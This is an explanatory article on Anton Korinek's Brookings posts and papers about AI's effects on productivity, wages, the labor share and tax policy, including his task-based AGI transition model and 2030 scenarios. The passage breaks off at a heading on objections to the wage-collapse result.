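# Anton Korinek's Brookings work on AI, productivity and the transition to AGI

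## Korinek's posts and papers at Brookings, and the economics behind them

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what artificial intelligence may do to growth, wages and the distribution of income. From 2021 he held a series of fellowships at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, and published much of his writing for policymakers there. He asks how much more an economy with advanced AI will produce, and how much of the gain will reach people who work for a living. A good part of his work is about when output could boom while pay collapses.

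Korinek studied financial crises before he turned to AI. He finished his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007 under Joseph Stiglitz, writing on emerging economies that borrow in dollars. He later developed a framework for regulating capital flows into such economies, and Brookings calls the framework influential in its profile *Anton Korinek*. He had long been interested in neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. Cole (2026) recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that he changed course in 2015, when he saw AI improving quickly and had just become a father. He warned his future colleagues about the switch before he joined the University of Virginia in 2018.

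### The posts

University web pages disagree about his standing at Brookings. UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek*, the page of Virginia's business school, still has him as a visiting fellow there, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Anton Korinek* has him as a visiting scholar. Both are out of date. The curriculum vitae on Brookings' own site, Korinek (2025), gives this order:

- Rubenstein Fellow, 2021 to 2023. This is a two-year post that, according to Brookings' *The David M. Rubenstein Fellows*, goes to ten early- and mid-career scholars at a time.
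- Nonresident Fellow, 2023/24.
- Visiting Fellow, 2024/25.

After that he became a Nonresident Senior Fellow, the title in the biography that accompanies PodRocket's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*. Brookings now lists him as a former fellow, for instance in the author line of *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The post seems to have ended in 2026, since the title page of *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), dated December 30, 2025, still lists Brookings among his affiliations.

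### The publications

Brookings has published him on the metaverse, household debt and Twitter as well as on AI and the economy. These are the pieces that matter here, in order:

- December 2021, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*: does advanced AI need a regulator of its own?
- August 2022, Korinek and Juelfs, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*: how should a society share out work and income if machines replace human labor and drive down wages?
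- February 2023, *Exploring the impact of language models on cognitive automation*: what will language models do to mental work? Korinek took up the question with the labor economist David Autor and two chatbots.
- May 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, *Machines of mind*: how much could AI that writes text and code raise productivity?
- August 2023, *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, with Katya Klinova: what tools would help to manage AI's impact on jobs?
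- July 2024, *Large Language Models level up*: what had the newest models gained in quality, speed and price?
- January 2026, the working paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI*: how should governments raise money as labor, and later human consumption, shrinks as a tax base?
- January 2026, the short article *The future of tax policy*: which of the current proposals for taxing AI make sense now, and which should wait?

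Korinek's best-known theoretical paper on AI is missing from the list because Brookings did not publish it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens to output and wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. The title page gives their affiliations as "University of Virginia, Brookings, and GovAI". GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The paper came out through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American network through which many economists circulate work before a journal accepts it. Brookings issued the 2026 tax paper in January, and Korinek and Lockwood then also released it as an NBER working paper.

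### Ties to Anthropic

Korinek's main connection to the AI industry is through Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late April 2025, Anthropic announced an Economic Advisory Council to guide its research on AI's economic effects, and PYMNTS listed Korinek as a member in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. Hendrick (2025) reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* that he takes no pay for the role so that he can remain independent as a researcher.

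He later took a job there. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the hire on March 11, 2026. Anthropic describes the job as leading a study of how transformative AI could reshape economic activity, on leave from his Virginia professorship. (Transformative AI, in the 2026 tax paper, means machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work, physical work included.)

The 2022 paper, the 2023 essay and the AGI paper of March 2024 came before either tie. Korinek already knew people at the companies by then, as he and Suh thank seminar participants at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for their comments. The two tax pieces, *The future of tax policy* and *Public finance in the age of AI*, came out while he sat on the council and about two months before the job became public. Brookings disclosed the unpaid seat on both web pages and added that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to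 review the recommendations.

The seat might matter because the tax article advises governments not to tax computing hardware in the short term, which a company that runs on such hardware would welcome. But the advice follows from a result in tax theory, decades older than Anthropic, that taxing the ordinary return to investment discourages investment. The article also recommends taxing monopoly profits in AI, which an AI company is unlikely to want. It gives its reasoning in full, so a reader who worries about the tie can check each step.

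### The concepts, in one small economy

Suppose an economy produces only bread, and making it takes ten tasks, from milling the grain to carrying the loaves to the shop. Machines can do four of the tasks, and people do the other six. People work a total of 60 hours, and the owners of machines supply 80 hours of machine time. An hour of either completes one unit of a task. Together they produce 100 loaves. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is standard.

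This is a **task-based model**: output comes from many tasks, and either labor or capital does each of them. The model also needs a rule for turning tasks into bread. Under the simplest rule, each task earns a fixed tenth of total income. If machines do *n* of the ten tasks, with *K* hours of machine time and *L* hours of work, output is

Y = B × (K/n)^(n/10) × (L/(10 − n))^((10 − n)/10)

K/n is the amount of each machine task, and L/(10 − n) is the amount of each human task. B is a constant, about 7.58, that makes the starting output 100. This formula is related to the production function in Korinek and Lockwood's working paper, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where α is the share of income that goes to capital. In the bread economy, α is n/10.

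**Labor productivity** is output per hour worked. Here, 100 loaves from 60 hours of work is about 1.67 loaves an hour. The **labor share** is the fraction of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital and other assets. People do six tenths of the tasks and earn 60 of the 100 loaves, so the labor share is 60 percent and the wage is one loaf an hour. The other 40 loaves go to the machines' owners for 80 hours of machine time, or half a loaf an hour.

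That price gap is the motive for **automation**, the use of a machine for a task that a person did. Suppose an inventor finds a way for the machines to shape dough. Machine time costs half as much as a baker's, so the bakeries switch. The 80 machine hours are now spread across five tasks, and the 60 hours of human work are concentrated in the other five. Output rises to 105 loaves, but total wages fall to 52.5 because people now do only half the tasks.

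Nobody worked longer or built a machine, so the whole 5 percent gain is growth in **total factor productivity** (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from more labor or capital. Economists use it as a measure of technology. If the owners then save and invest until they have 120 hours of machine time, output rises to 128.6 loaves and wages to 64.3. This second rise comes from the extra machines, so it counts as growth in labor productivity but not in TFP.

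| | Machine hours | Output | Output per hour worked | Labor share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 100 | 1.67 | 60% | 60 |
| A fifth task automated | 80 | 105.0 | 1.75 | 50% | 52.5 |
| The same, with more machines | 120 | 128.6 | 2.14 | 50% | 64.3 |
| Augmentation instead | 80 | 105.9 | 1.76 | 60% | 63.5 |

Between the start and the third row, output rises 29 percent and total wages rise 7 percent, while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. Wages rise because half of 128.6 is more than six tenths of 100. A falling labor share therefore does not show whether workers are getting poorer. In this economy, they are worse off than at the start until machine time passes about 104 hours, and better off after that.

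The last row shows **augmentation**, in which a machine makes a person more productive at a task that the person still does. Here the bakers still handle the dough, as they did at the start, but a free tool makes every hour of their work 10 percent more productive. Output rises to 105.9 loaves, about as much as with automation alone. But people still do six tasks out of ten, so their pay rises in proportion, to 63.5, whereas automation alone lowered it.

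Whether software automates or augments work depends partly on how finely one divides the work into tasks. Korinek and Suh break down teaching economics, which the US government lists as a single task of economists, into planning, preparing slides, answering questions, grading and other smaller tasks. A program that does the grading automates that task and augments the teacher. If programs take over most of the smaller tasks, they replace the teacher. Employers have some choice between augmenting and automating. Baily and colleagues give the example of a call center, which can use AI to help its operators or reorganize so that AI handles more and more queries without them.

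The rows of the table also match three kinds of technological progress that Korinek and Juelfs distinguish. Progress is neutral when labor's pay grows in proportion to output, which they consider a fair description of the economy since the Industrial Revolution. Progress is biased against labor when pay grows more slowly than output, and they cite work by Karabarbounis and Neiman that documents this for most countries in recent decades. Progress is labor-saving in absolute terms when pay falls while output rises. This could happen to the workforce as a whole but has not yet. However, large groups of less-educated American workers have seen their real wages stagnate or decline, and Korinek and Juelfs cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that attributes most of the declines to automation.

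New machines won't always rescue wages as they did in the bread economy. Korinek and Juelfs also cite models, by Korinek and Stiglitz, in which wages can fall even though capital keeps accumulating. The rule that each task earns a fixed tenth assumes that the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production, is exactly one. Korinek and Suh generally assume it is less than one, so a shortage of any one task holds back output more than it does here.

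### Estimates, theory and policy advice

Korinek's papers use these concepts in different ways and should be judged differently. The 2023 essay takes measured productivity gains in particular jobs and scales them up to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The scaling rests on judgments about how widely and how quickly firms will adopt the technology. Productivity statistics can eventually show that an estimate was wrong, but they are imperfect evidence. Baily and colleagues argue that official figures measure the output of knowledge workers badly, so a disappointing number could reflect either weak technology or poor measurement.

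The AGI paper is theory, and data cannot refute it in the same way. An economist can use a model to prove that an outcome is possible and to identify the assumption responsible for it. In the bread economy, a very small example, automation cuts wages when the stock of machines is fixed, but wages recover if the stock grows enough. The scenarios in such a paper follow from stated assumptions and have no probabilities attached. Algebra cannot establish whether the real economy will satisfy those assumptions.

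The papers on work and taxes give advice that depends on a value judgment as well as an economic model. Korinek and Juelfs rank outcomes by the total well-being of the population, the utilitarian standard. Someone who thinks people ought to work, for instance, could accept all their equations and still reject the conclusion. The advice is also conditional on large-scale displacement of labor, which Korinek and Lockwood write is not certain, since people may still want some goods and services from other humans. They focus on scenarios with heavy displacement because many experts predict it and because existing tax systems would struggle most with it.

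## Estimates of how much AI will raise output

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Korinek and the economists Martin Baily of Brookings and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford predicted an AI-powered productivity boom in their essay *Machines of mind*. In September 2026, Korinek returned to the question with a much more detailed model, built at Anthropic with the growth economist Charles Jones and three others. Both works use the same theorem to scale up gains in particular tasks to the whole economy, but they differ sharply on how much faster innovation will add to output.

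### Evidence from early language models

The essay's evidence is dated because it comes from tools that are several generations old. Baily and colleagues cite work by Kalliamvakou in which software engineers coded up to twice as fast with Codex, a tool built on the language model GPT-3. Noy and Zhang found a similar speed-up for many writing tasks. Korinek reviewed 25 ways of using language models in economic research and estimated, based on his own judgment rather than measurement, that they could make economists 10 to 20 percent more productive.

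The best evidence came from a real call center, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that operators became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant. The least experienced operators gained over 30 percent. Customers were also in a better mood, and fewer operators quit.

Productivity gains in a whole job are usually smaller than gains in a single task. Someone who spends a quarter of the week drafting text and learns to draft twice as fast frees an eighth of the week, enough to get about 14 percent more done. An economy-wide estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of people's work AI affects.

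### The level of output

Baily and colleagues describe two ways these gains reach the whole economy. In the first, AI makes workers better at producing what they already produce. Baily and colleagues estimate this effect with Hulten's theorem, under which a productivity gain in one sector of a competitive economy raises total output by the gain times the sector's share of the economy. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two, and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of value added. Output then rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent.

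The theorem is exact only for small gains, but the error here is minor. In the bread economy, a tool that made all human work 10 percent more productive raised output by 5.9 percent, compared with the theorem's estimate of 6 percent. A 30 percent productivity gain would raise output by 17 percent, or by 16 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

The 60 percent weight is a bigger problem. Baily and colleagues define it as the wage bill for cognitive tasks, but all wages are only about 60 percent of US income, so the weight leaves almost nothing for the pay of cooks, drivers and builders. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measure, which is narrower and covers businesses outside farming, the pay of all workers was 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026.

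Korinek's 2026 paper points to a lower weight. It sets the labor share at 60 percent and counts 62.4 percent of workers in cognitive occupations, which puts cognitive wages at about 37 percent of income. With that weight, the same 30 percent gain raises output by 11 percent instead of 18. The right weight is probably somewhat above 37 percent, since managers and professionals earn more than average and manual jobs include some cognitive tasks, but it can't be close to 60 percent.

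The 30 percent figure is also an illustration. Baily and colleagues consider Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI would raise *global* GDP by 7 percent reasonable, but they do not explain why the figure in their own example is more than twice that.

### The growth rate

The second channel is innovation. Cognitive workers also invent things, and managers bring new methods into use. Baily and colleagues reason that if AI makes this work 20 percent more productive, productivity growth rises from 2 percent to 2.4 percent a year and stays there. They call this channel "ultimately more important" because growth compounds.

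They write that the economy would be 5 percent larger after a decade. An extra 0.4 points a year actually compounds to about 4 percent. The slip is small, but the essay's chart contains a larger jump. It starts from a baseline of 1.5 percent growth, and its most optimistic line adds a full percentage point for innovation. A 20 percent speed-up of 1.5 percent is only 0.3 points. The difference is large after 20 years:

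| Assumption | Yearly growth before the level gain | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1.5% | 1.35 |
| 18% level gain | 1.5% | 1.59 |
| Level gain, and growth 20% faster | 1.8% | 1.69 |
| Level gain, and a full extra point of growth, as in the chart | 2.5% | 1.93 |

The "near doubling" of output that Baily and colleagues describe requires researchers and managers to become about 67 percent more productive, not 20 percent. The size of this productivity gain also determines which channel matters more. Innovation would take about 56 years to add as much output as the 18 percent level gain if it adds 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and about 17 years if it adds a full point.

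### Slow adoption and missing output

Baily and colleagues did not expect immediate gains. They point to the **productivity J-curve**, a pattern Brynjolfsson and co-authors described in 2021, in which a major new technology raises productivity only after firms have invested in new skills and ways of working, and measured productivity can dip in the meantime. For example, if a law firm's staff spend a tenth of their hours learning a system and rewriting procedures, the firm bills less for the same hours worked. Statisticians do not count the new procedures as output, so the firm's productivity appears to fall. It rises later, when the procedures start to save time.

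Electricity and the first computers took decades to raise productivity significantly. Baily and colleagues thought language models might spread faster because they run on the existing internet, respond to ordinary language and require no new equipment from users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but the number of people who tried it doesn't show how quickly firms will reorganize around it, which is the process the J-curve describes.

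They also expected "silent" productivity growth that does not appear in the statistics. Where output is hard to measure, statisticians sometimes assume that it is proportional to the labor used, so measured productivity cannot rise even if the work improves. This problem affects the headline US productivity figure less than it affects GDP, because statisticians make the assumption mostly for government and nonprofit work, which the headline figure excludes.

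### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, replace the essay's single multiplication with a task-based model of the US economy up to 2030. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. AI can automate or augment only the cognitive work. Its effect on technology is approximately a product of four numbers:

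TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of human tasks within AI's reach × share of that work actually done with AI × gain on each piece of work

This is Hulten's theorem again, with the essay's 30 percent broken into parts. In the middle scenario the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The last number is a natural logarithm; 0.45 corresponds to a 57 percent gain.)

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
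|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Human tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030, compared with no AI** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
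| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Levels in 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable and investors build more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

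Only the starting points come from data. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can be used for 14 percent of human tasks in mid-2026, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. They assume that people do 10 percent of that work with AI, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The starting productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent are based on evidence from field trials and leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher, at almost five times the normal speed, and only the extreme scenario's gains rise substantially toward that figure.

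In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, so total labor income is almost the same. Tabarrok (2026) calls this point striking in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. But a large amount of income shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

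The wage results depend on how fast investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below its no-AI level. If investors could add unlimited capital without lowering its return, the average wage would be 30.1 percent above that level. Unemployment depends on how fast cognitive wages fall, which is also uncertain. If they could fall freely, few cognitive workers would be out of work for long, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower.

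To see which scenario the public expects, the authors had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new kind of job. The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would handle six of eight listed tasks, people would use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and it would cut the time needed for a suitable task by a third. About 30 percent expected no time savings, while 49 percent expected AI to cut the time at least in half.

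When the authors ran each full set of answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 3 to 19 percent. For everything they did not ask about, the authors used the substantial scenario's values. The survey shows what respondents' beliefs would imply if the model were right, but it adds no evidence about what AI will do.

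Some of the model's omissions could change its results a lot. It has no robots, so AI does no physical work, which is the main reason the model stops in 2030. It doesn't allow for a slump in which laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. Displaced office workers who find jobs in another occupation immediately earn its full wage, which makes the outcome for workers look better than it should. The model also leaves out financial crises, politics and catastrophic risks from AI.

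### Why innovation adds so little by 2030

In the 2026 model, faster innovation raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In 2023, Korinek had called faster innovation the more important channel.

Part of the gap comes from the time horizon, because the essay's extra 0.4 percentage points a year would add only about 1.4 percent between mid-2026 and 2030. The rest comes from two modeling choices.

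One assumption, based on work by Bloom, Jones and co-authors, is that new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. In the essay's example, research becomes 20 percent more productive. Under this assumption, growth in ideas still speeds up by 20 percent at first, but the extra growth then fades, whereas in the essay it continues forever. The stock of ideas ends up permanently about 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and half of that gain takes roughly 14 years to arrive.

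Second, the share of GDP spent on research in the model does not depend on AI, and it buys the same mix of goods and services as other spending. AI therefore boosts research only as much as it boosts GDP, and physical tasks hold back both. That seems too pessimistic for research, which involves a lot of cognitive work. Baily, Byrne and colleagues report in their spring 2026 review, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, that scientists use Claude far more than their share of employment would suggest, nearly as intensively as programmers do.

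Korinek and colleagues describe their innovation effects as "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas raise the productivity of human work but never improve AI or automate more tasks. The model treats AI's progress as an assumption, which rules out the feedback in which AI helps to build better AI. Korinek and three other co-authors study that feedback in a separate 2026 paper on explosive growth.

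### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the same theorem and gets a much smaller number. According to Korinek and colleagues, his 2025 estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below the 1.6 percent of their modest scenario. He adds up the cost savings on the tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, weighting each task by its share of the economy. The total is small if AI profitably changes only a small fraction of tasks over the period and saves a moderate amount on each.

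In the modest scenario, AI could be applied to 20 percent of human tasks and people use it for 20 percent of that work, so it affects 4 percent of what workers do. A 35 percent gain on that work adds less than 1 percent to TFP. Averaged over all cognitive work, the gain is about 2 percent, compared with about 9 percent in the substantial scenario and the 30 percent that Baily and colleagues assumed over a decade or two. Most of the dispute is therefore about how far AI will spread and how much it will save, rather than about economic theory.

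A low estimate may prove too low because both numbers can change. Basing the savings on early trials assumes that AI has stopped improving, and the modest scenario does keep the gain per task fixed until 2030. High estimates may overstate diffusion, since firms may use a capable system for only a small part of what it can do.

### What the data show so far

US productivity figures are not yet enough to distinguish between these estimates. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and the increase over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

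Productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), an August release whose figures the agency has since revised. That is respectable growth but not a boom, since it beats the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and only equals the average since 1947. The period starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. If the essay's 18 percent gain were spread evenly over ten years on top of 1.5 percent growth, productivity would be rising by about 3.2 percent a year. The essay's J-curve allows for a slow start, so its forecast is hard to refute this early.

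The 2026 model implies that AI has raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in total (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35), using its mid-2026 inputs and the substantial scenario's starting gain of 0.35 in logarithms (about 42 percent). That effect is too small to detect in a series whose quarterly growth rate, in the August figures, fell from 5.2 percent in mid-2025 to 0.8 percent in early 2026.

Evidence from firms is also mixed. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues list field studies that found gains in writing, coding and customer service, but also cite a McKinsey report in which more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Earnings are an imperfect test, because competition can force firms to pass productivity gains on to customers. Still, a large early advantage would probably show up in some firms' profits, and some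 companies do credit AI with an improvement.

In their spring 2026 review, Baily and his new co-authors still describe AI's effect on labor productivity as uncertain. Adoption figures vary by survey. About 17 percent of firms used AI in a representative Census Bureau survey in March 2026, compared with 88 percent in a McKinsey survey that included many large corporations. In a Gallup poll, half of US workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily. Baily and his co-authors expect a "noteworthy" increase in productivity, but give a wide range for its size and timing. They also caution that earlier digital technologies already contribute to today's productivity growth. If the effect of those technologies is fading, generative AI has to replace it before total growth rises.

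Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the divergence between their scenarios to come after 2027. In the substantial scenario, the effect would be easy to see, with GDP growing by 5.4 percent in the year to 2030, faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the modest scenario, AI would add only 0.4 percentage points to growth that year, a gain that economists might struggle to attribute to AI.

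## A model of wages and the labor share on the way to AGI

The scenarios to 2030 end while people still do most of the work. Korinek and Suh model the economy up to the point where machines can do every task. Their main result is that wages can rise for much of this transition and then collapse.

### Tasks ranked by computing power

Korinek and Suh break each job into small tasks and rank the tasks by complexity. Their preferred measure is compute, the amount of calculation a machine needs to do a task. Walking over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet column.

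In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, like the performance of computer chips, which has doubled about every two years for six decades. The model takes this progress as given and varies how human tasks are distributed by complexity. If the human brain can do only a limited amount of computation, task complexity has a maximum, and AGI arrives when machines reach it. If there is no maximum, people always keep some tasks, though fewer each year.

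Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and A the level of technology. A unit of capital and a unit of labor produce the same amount in any task that both can do.

Labor is scarce as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Each machine task then gets more capital than each human task gets labor. People work only on tasks that machines cannot do, and a unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output and the wage are

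Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

Once Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches K/L, labor and capital become interchangeable. Too few human-only tasks remain to employ everyone, so some people work at tasks machines also do, and employers won't pay them more than a machine costs. Output is then A × (K + L), and each unit of labor or capital earns A.

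When K = L = A = 1 and σ = 0.5, a case that Korinek and Suh plot, the formulas simplify to Y = 1/(Φ² + (1−Φ)²) and w = Y² × (1−Φ)².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
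| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Before any tasks are automated, capital is useless and workers have to do every task. As machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, so output and wages rise. But workers are also crowding into fewer tasks, which makes an extra hour of their time less valuable. Once about 29 percent of tasks are automated, this crowding outweighs the gain and wages start to fall. At 50 percent, output has doubled, but the wage is back to what it would be with no machines. Automating the other half of the tasks changes neither output nor wages, because the economy still has only one unit of capital per worker.

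### The race between automation and investment

Wages always come back down in this example because the capital stock is fixed. If investors doubled it at the point where machines can do half of all tasks, the wage would be 1.78 instead of 1.

With unlimited capital, the wage would approach A × (1−Φ)^(1/(σ−1)). In the example, this ceiling is 4 when machines can do half of the tasks, 100 at 90 percent and 10,000 at 99 percent, but it drops to 1 at 100 percent. Enough investment can therefore make people very well paid as long as they still do a small share of essential tasks, but it can't raise their wages above 1 once machines can do everything. At 99 percent, the economy needs more than 99 units of capital per worker just to keep the wage above 1.

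Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their parameters, if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks forever at a steady rate below 9 percent a year, wages and output both grow in the long run at twice that rate. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow but output grows faster, so the labor share approaches zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it approaches one, which contradicts their own formulas.) Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up with automation and the wage falls to its floor, A.

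### Four simulations

All four simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income. The AGI dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | People lose 1% of their remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost in step with output |
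| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task by year 20 | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task by year 5 | The same takeoff, earlier | Collapse at about year 3 |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail stays human | Slower growth after the burst | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

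In the burst scenario, wages collapse because automation outpaces investment. They take nine years to recover, when the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again. A collapse in wages therefore does not prove that AGI has arrived, and it need not be permanent.

The 18 percent growth rate follows from the chosen parameters. Once machines can do everything, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.10 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2 for their preference for smooth consumption, gives 0.18. If a unit of capital produced only 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. The parameters also determine how far wages collapse, from 1.40 to a floor of 0.50, a fall of 64 percent. The collapse itself is more robust, since Korinek and Suh prove that it happens at full automation however much people save.

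Nobody in the model becomes poor, because a single household does all the work and owns all the capital. Real households that own little capital would have little other income to rely on if wages fell.

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), published in the IMF's magazine in December 2023, presented the three scenarios other than the burst. Korinek gave each a probability of more than 10 percent and urged policymakers to test their plans against all three. He repeated the estimate in an October 2024 talk at the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, but put the fastest route to AGI at three to five years. The probabilities are his own judgment and only lower bounds, so they leave most of the total unassigned.

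### Resources, research and reserved jobs

Workers do worse if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When 10 percent of income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. As more machines share the same minerals, each new one adds less output, and eventually investors stop adding them. Automation continues and outpaces the growth in machines, even though people never quite run out of tasks.

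Automated research helps workers. The wage floor equals A, the level of technology, so if AI raises A quickly, even workers who compete directly with machines get richer, although their share of income still falls. In this extension, output heads to infinity within a finite time once

Γ / ((1−Φ) × (1−θ)) > 1

Here Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps new research. Suppose θ is −1, so discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, and machines can do half of research tasks. If they can also do 60 percent of ordinary production, the ratio is 0.63 and growth does not explode. If they can do 80 percent, the ratio is 1.25 and growth explodes. Korinek and Suh derive this condition with an elasticity of one, which makes bottlenecks weaker than in the rest of their paper.

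*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, models a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up work in others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite in the model. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

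Research may not speed up that smoothly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the problem that adding AI researchers helps less when they cannot work in parallel. An experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, however many researchers are available. Korinek and Suh also expect fixed resources to eventually slow both research and production. They do not model automated research and fixed resources together, so their model cannot show how long the gains for workers would last.

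Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs nostalgic and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of them, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024) lists eight sources of demand for human workers after AGI, including licensing laws, distrust of machines, religion and the appeal of watching human athletes, but Korinek expects most of them to erode. Keeping human judges, for example, would be hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

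A government could instead slow automation down. In the 20-year AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely until about year 14 and then holds it back, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. In principle, that lost output could have paid workers far more than the wages the policy protects.

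Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In another extension, workers differ in the most complex task they can do, and the frontier passes them one by one. Workers whose limit is below the frontier earn only A, while the shrinking group above it can earn more and more.

### Objections to the wage collapse

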